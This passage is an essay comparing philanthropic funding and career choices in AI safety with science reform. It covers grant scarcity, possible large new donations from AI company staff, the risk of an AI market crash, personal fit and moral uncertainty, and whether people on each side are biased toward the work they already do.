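Small applicants still struggle for money. A new initiative, grantmaking.ai, gave $1 million this year to 33 of 581 projects. Its reviewers had endorsed 91, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from that round. The Long-Term Future Fund, which for years made 100 to 200 small grants annually, made 20 in 2025 and then closed. Its successor is still raising money. MATS turns away at least 93% of its applicants. The field has many hopeful beginners but few people who can found an organisation, supervise researchers or judge a proposal.

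A donor with $20,000 might therefore find a better use for each dollar than a donor with $20 million. As another example, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* says that billionaires have most of the obvious opportunities covered, but that some partisan groups and political candidates can't take certain kinds of institutional money and depend on small donors.

AI safety may get much more money. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could support $37 billion to $100 billion of giving a year once Anthropic and OpenAI have both gone public. Anthropic has since gone public. Only part of that giving would go to AI safety, but even 2% of the lower figure would be $740 million a year. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) models how much money could reach the field and how much the field could use well.

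In *The Flood*, Leicht worries that such sums could harm American AI policy, because Washington has only a handful of AI safety advocacy groups and they think alike. If the new donors give everything to those groups, they could provoke opponents and make politicians suspicious of the whole subject. An extra dollar would then do more harm than good. Alignment research can probably absorb more money than advocacy can, because researchers can spend it on computing power, and Coefficient Giving already encourages its grantees to ask for more computing power.

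Money for AI safety could also disappear. Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted had asked Claude, which answered 10%, but would have guessed higher. Many safety donors hold their wealth in AI, so a crash would make them poorer just as everyone else lost interest. Another commenter suggested that this might not matter much, because money for safety would do far less good if AI had stalled.

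Science reform is a partial hedge against a crash that delays transformative AI. A ten-year delay would give slow reforms time to work, and the donors who now put 1% of their money into them might wish they had given more.

### Personal fit

Comparisons between causes describe an average dollar or an average person, but someone choosing a job may be better suited to one cause than the other. Suppose a typical job in AI safety does 10 units of good and a typical job in science reform does 4. An economist who has spent 15 years studying grant agencies might be twice as good as the typical reformer and a third as good as the typical safety researcher. She would do 8 units of good in science reform and about 3 in AI safety.

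She should also subtract what the next candidate would have done in her place. Alignment training programmes have so many applicants for each place that the person who just misses out is probably almost as good as the one who just gets in. In science reform there may be no next candidate. Karnofsky couldn't find anyone to lead the organisation he wanted in 2015.

Personal fit can also favour a move into AI safety. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up an institute for mathematicians who want to work in the field, and hopes to hire 10 to 30 of them by January 2027. After this year's results, some mathematicians may feel that AI has already taken their old job. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, pays people up to $200,000 while they change careers, and decides on applications in 12 days on average.

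Someone who knows science funding might not need to choose between the fields. 80,000 Hours lists experience at an agency such as DARPA or NIH as good preparation for making AI safety grants. Luke Muehlhauser estimates that a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that if the post stays empty, the money usually goes unspent for another year.

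That figure overstates what the new person adds, because the $30 million could still be granted later if nobody is hired. If a year's delay reduces the money's value by a fifth, which is a guess, hiring the grantmaker would be worth $6 million, still many times the grantmaker's salary. But these jobs are hard to get. Coefficient Giving wrote in September that it was hiring aggressively, yet by mid-October its careers page listed no open roles.

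### Why a funder might pay for both

Whether alignment research or science reform does more good can depend on how much future people count, which a donor may be unsure about. Suppose an alignment project cuts the risk of extinction by 2 in a million, and a science reform saves 50,000 lives. If only people alive today count, the alignment project saves 16,000 lives in expectation, and the reform does about three times as much good. If future people also count, and extinction would mean the loss of 800 billion lives, the same project saves 1.6 million in expectation.

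For a donor who is 90% sure that only living people count, the average for the alignment project is still about 174,000 lives (10% of 1.6 million plus 90% of 16,000), more than three times the figure for science reform. A donor who follows this average would give everything to alignment because of a moral view they think is probably wrong. One alternative is to split the money in proportion to their confidence in each view, with $90 million for science reform and $10 million for alignment. This gives up some expected value, which a strict utilitarian would object to, but it prevents a single guess about the number of future people from determining the whole budget.

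Coefficient Giving tries to make the marginal dollar do equal good across grants within a cause, and sometimes across causes. But it also divides its budget between worldviews. When it launched its growth fund, it listed the fund under global health and wellbeing, and AI under global catastrophic risks. The fund therefore competed for money more with malaria nets and cleaner air than with alignment research.

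Berger and Reid supported the fund because they think scientific and technological progress has been the main source of rising living standards. They cite an estimate by Jones and Summers that each dollar of research and development returns $14.40 to society, and they blame regulation and slow-moving institutions, including the NSF and NIH, for slowing progress. They also thought the timing was good because politicians in both American parties had become interested in building more and improving science policy, and other donors were willing to help. Good Ventures put in $60 million, and private funders, including the technology entrepreneur Patrick Collison, matched it. Some of that money would probably never have gone to AI safety.

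The fund's commitment lasts three years, which Berger and Reid considered long enough to see early signs of progress and short enough to change course. If Lifland and colleagues are right, superhuman AI researchers will have arrived by the time the commitment ends in early 2028.

The AI budget is much larger mostly because of timing. Coefficient Giving thinks transformative AI may come within a few years. It also expects many new donors and wants organisations to be big enough to use their money, since hiring and planning take months however much money an organisation has. One team plans specifically for transformative AI arriving early, while the others hedge across dates, and Coefficient Giving believes most of its AI work would be worth doing even if transformative AI came late. One grant this year, $160 million for Geoffrey Irving's new organisation Resolution, was larger than the growth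 fund's entire three-year budget.

Tuna sees safety and progress as compatible. She told Forbes India that early nuclear accidents led America to regulate nuclear power almost out of existence, and that more thoughtful rules at the start might have prevented the accidents and left more room for innovation. On this view, a donor who wants faster progress has a reason to fund AI safety too.

### Do people just defend the work they like?

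A sceptic could attribute the whole debate to habit, since science reformers and alignment researchers each reach conclusions that favour the work they already do.

On both sides, some of the arguments come from people with a stake in the answer. The best-known calculation of the value of science reform came from Clancy, who ran a programme that depended on the result. Open Philanthropy's *Announcing the new leader of our Abundance and Growth Fund* credits his earlier grants with a major role in the decision to start the fund he now leads. The announcement, by Berger and Reid, doesn't discuss the obvious objection that AI might overtake the work, which their colleagues took seriously. Much of the case for becoming an AI safety grantmaker, in turn, comes from people who already do the job or want to hire someone for it. 80,000 Hours discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder and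 used to employ the writer of its career guide.

Still, habit can't explain everything, because some people have changed their minds. Clancy was at first frustrated that anyone doubted the value of faster science. Colleagues raised the worry when he joined Open Philanthropy, and he spent about a year testing it. He told 80,000 Hours that a bad answer could have led his programme to fund steering science instead, or to leave science altogether for something like farm animal welfare. He ended up defending his programme, but he also published the figures that critics can use against it.

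Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's CEO, changed his view of AI more. He joined the organisation to work on global health and was "a bit skeptical" of its interest in AI, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. For several years he half expected AI progress to slow down. In his March letter he conceded that people with short AI timelines had predicted events much better than he had, and his organisation now spends about 25 times as much a year on AI safety as on the growth fund. Stuart Buck, who ran the Arnold Foundation's metascience grants, now helps evaluate AI safety projects for another funder.

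These are a few prominent people, and those who never reconsidered don't write letters saying so. People also tend to like the work they believe in, since that is often why they chose it. A fairer test would borrow preregistration from the science reformers. Before the next round of forecasts comes out, a science reformer could write down which result would make them leave for AI safety, and an alignment researcher could write down what would persuade them that their field had enough people. Others could then check whether they changed fields.
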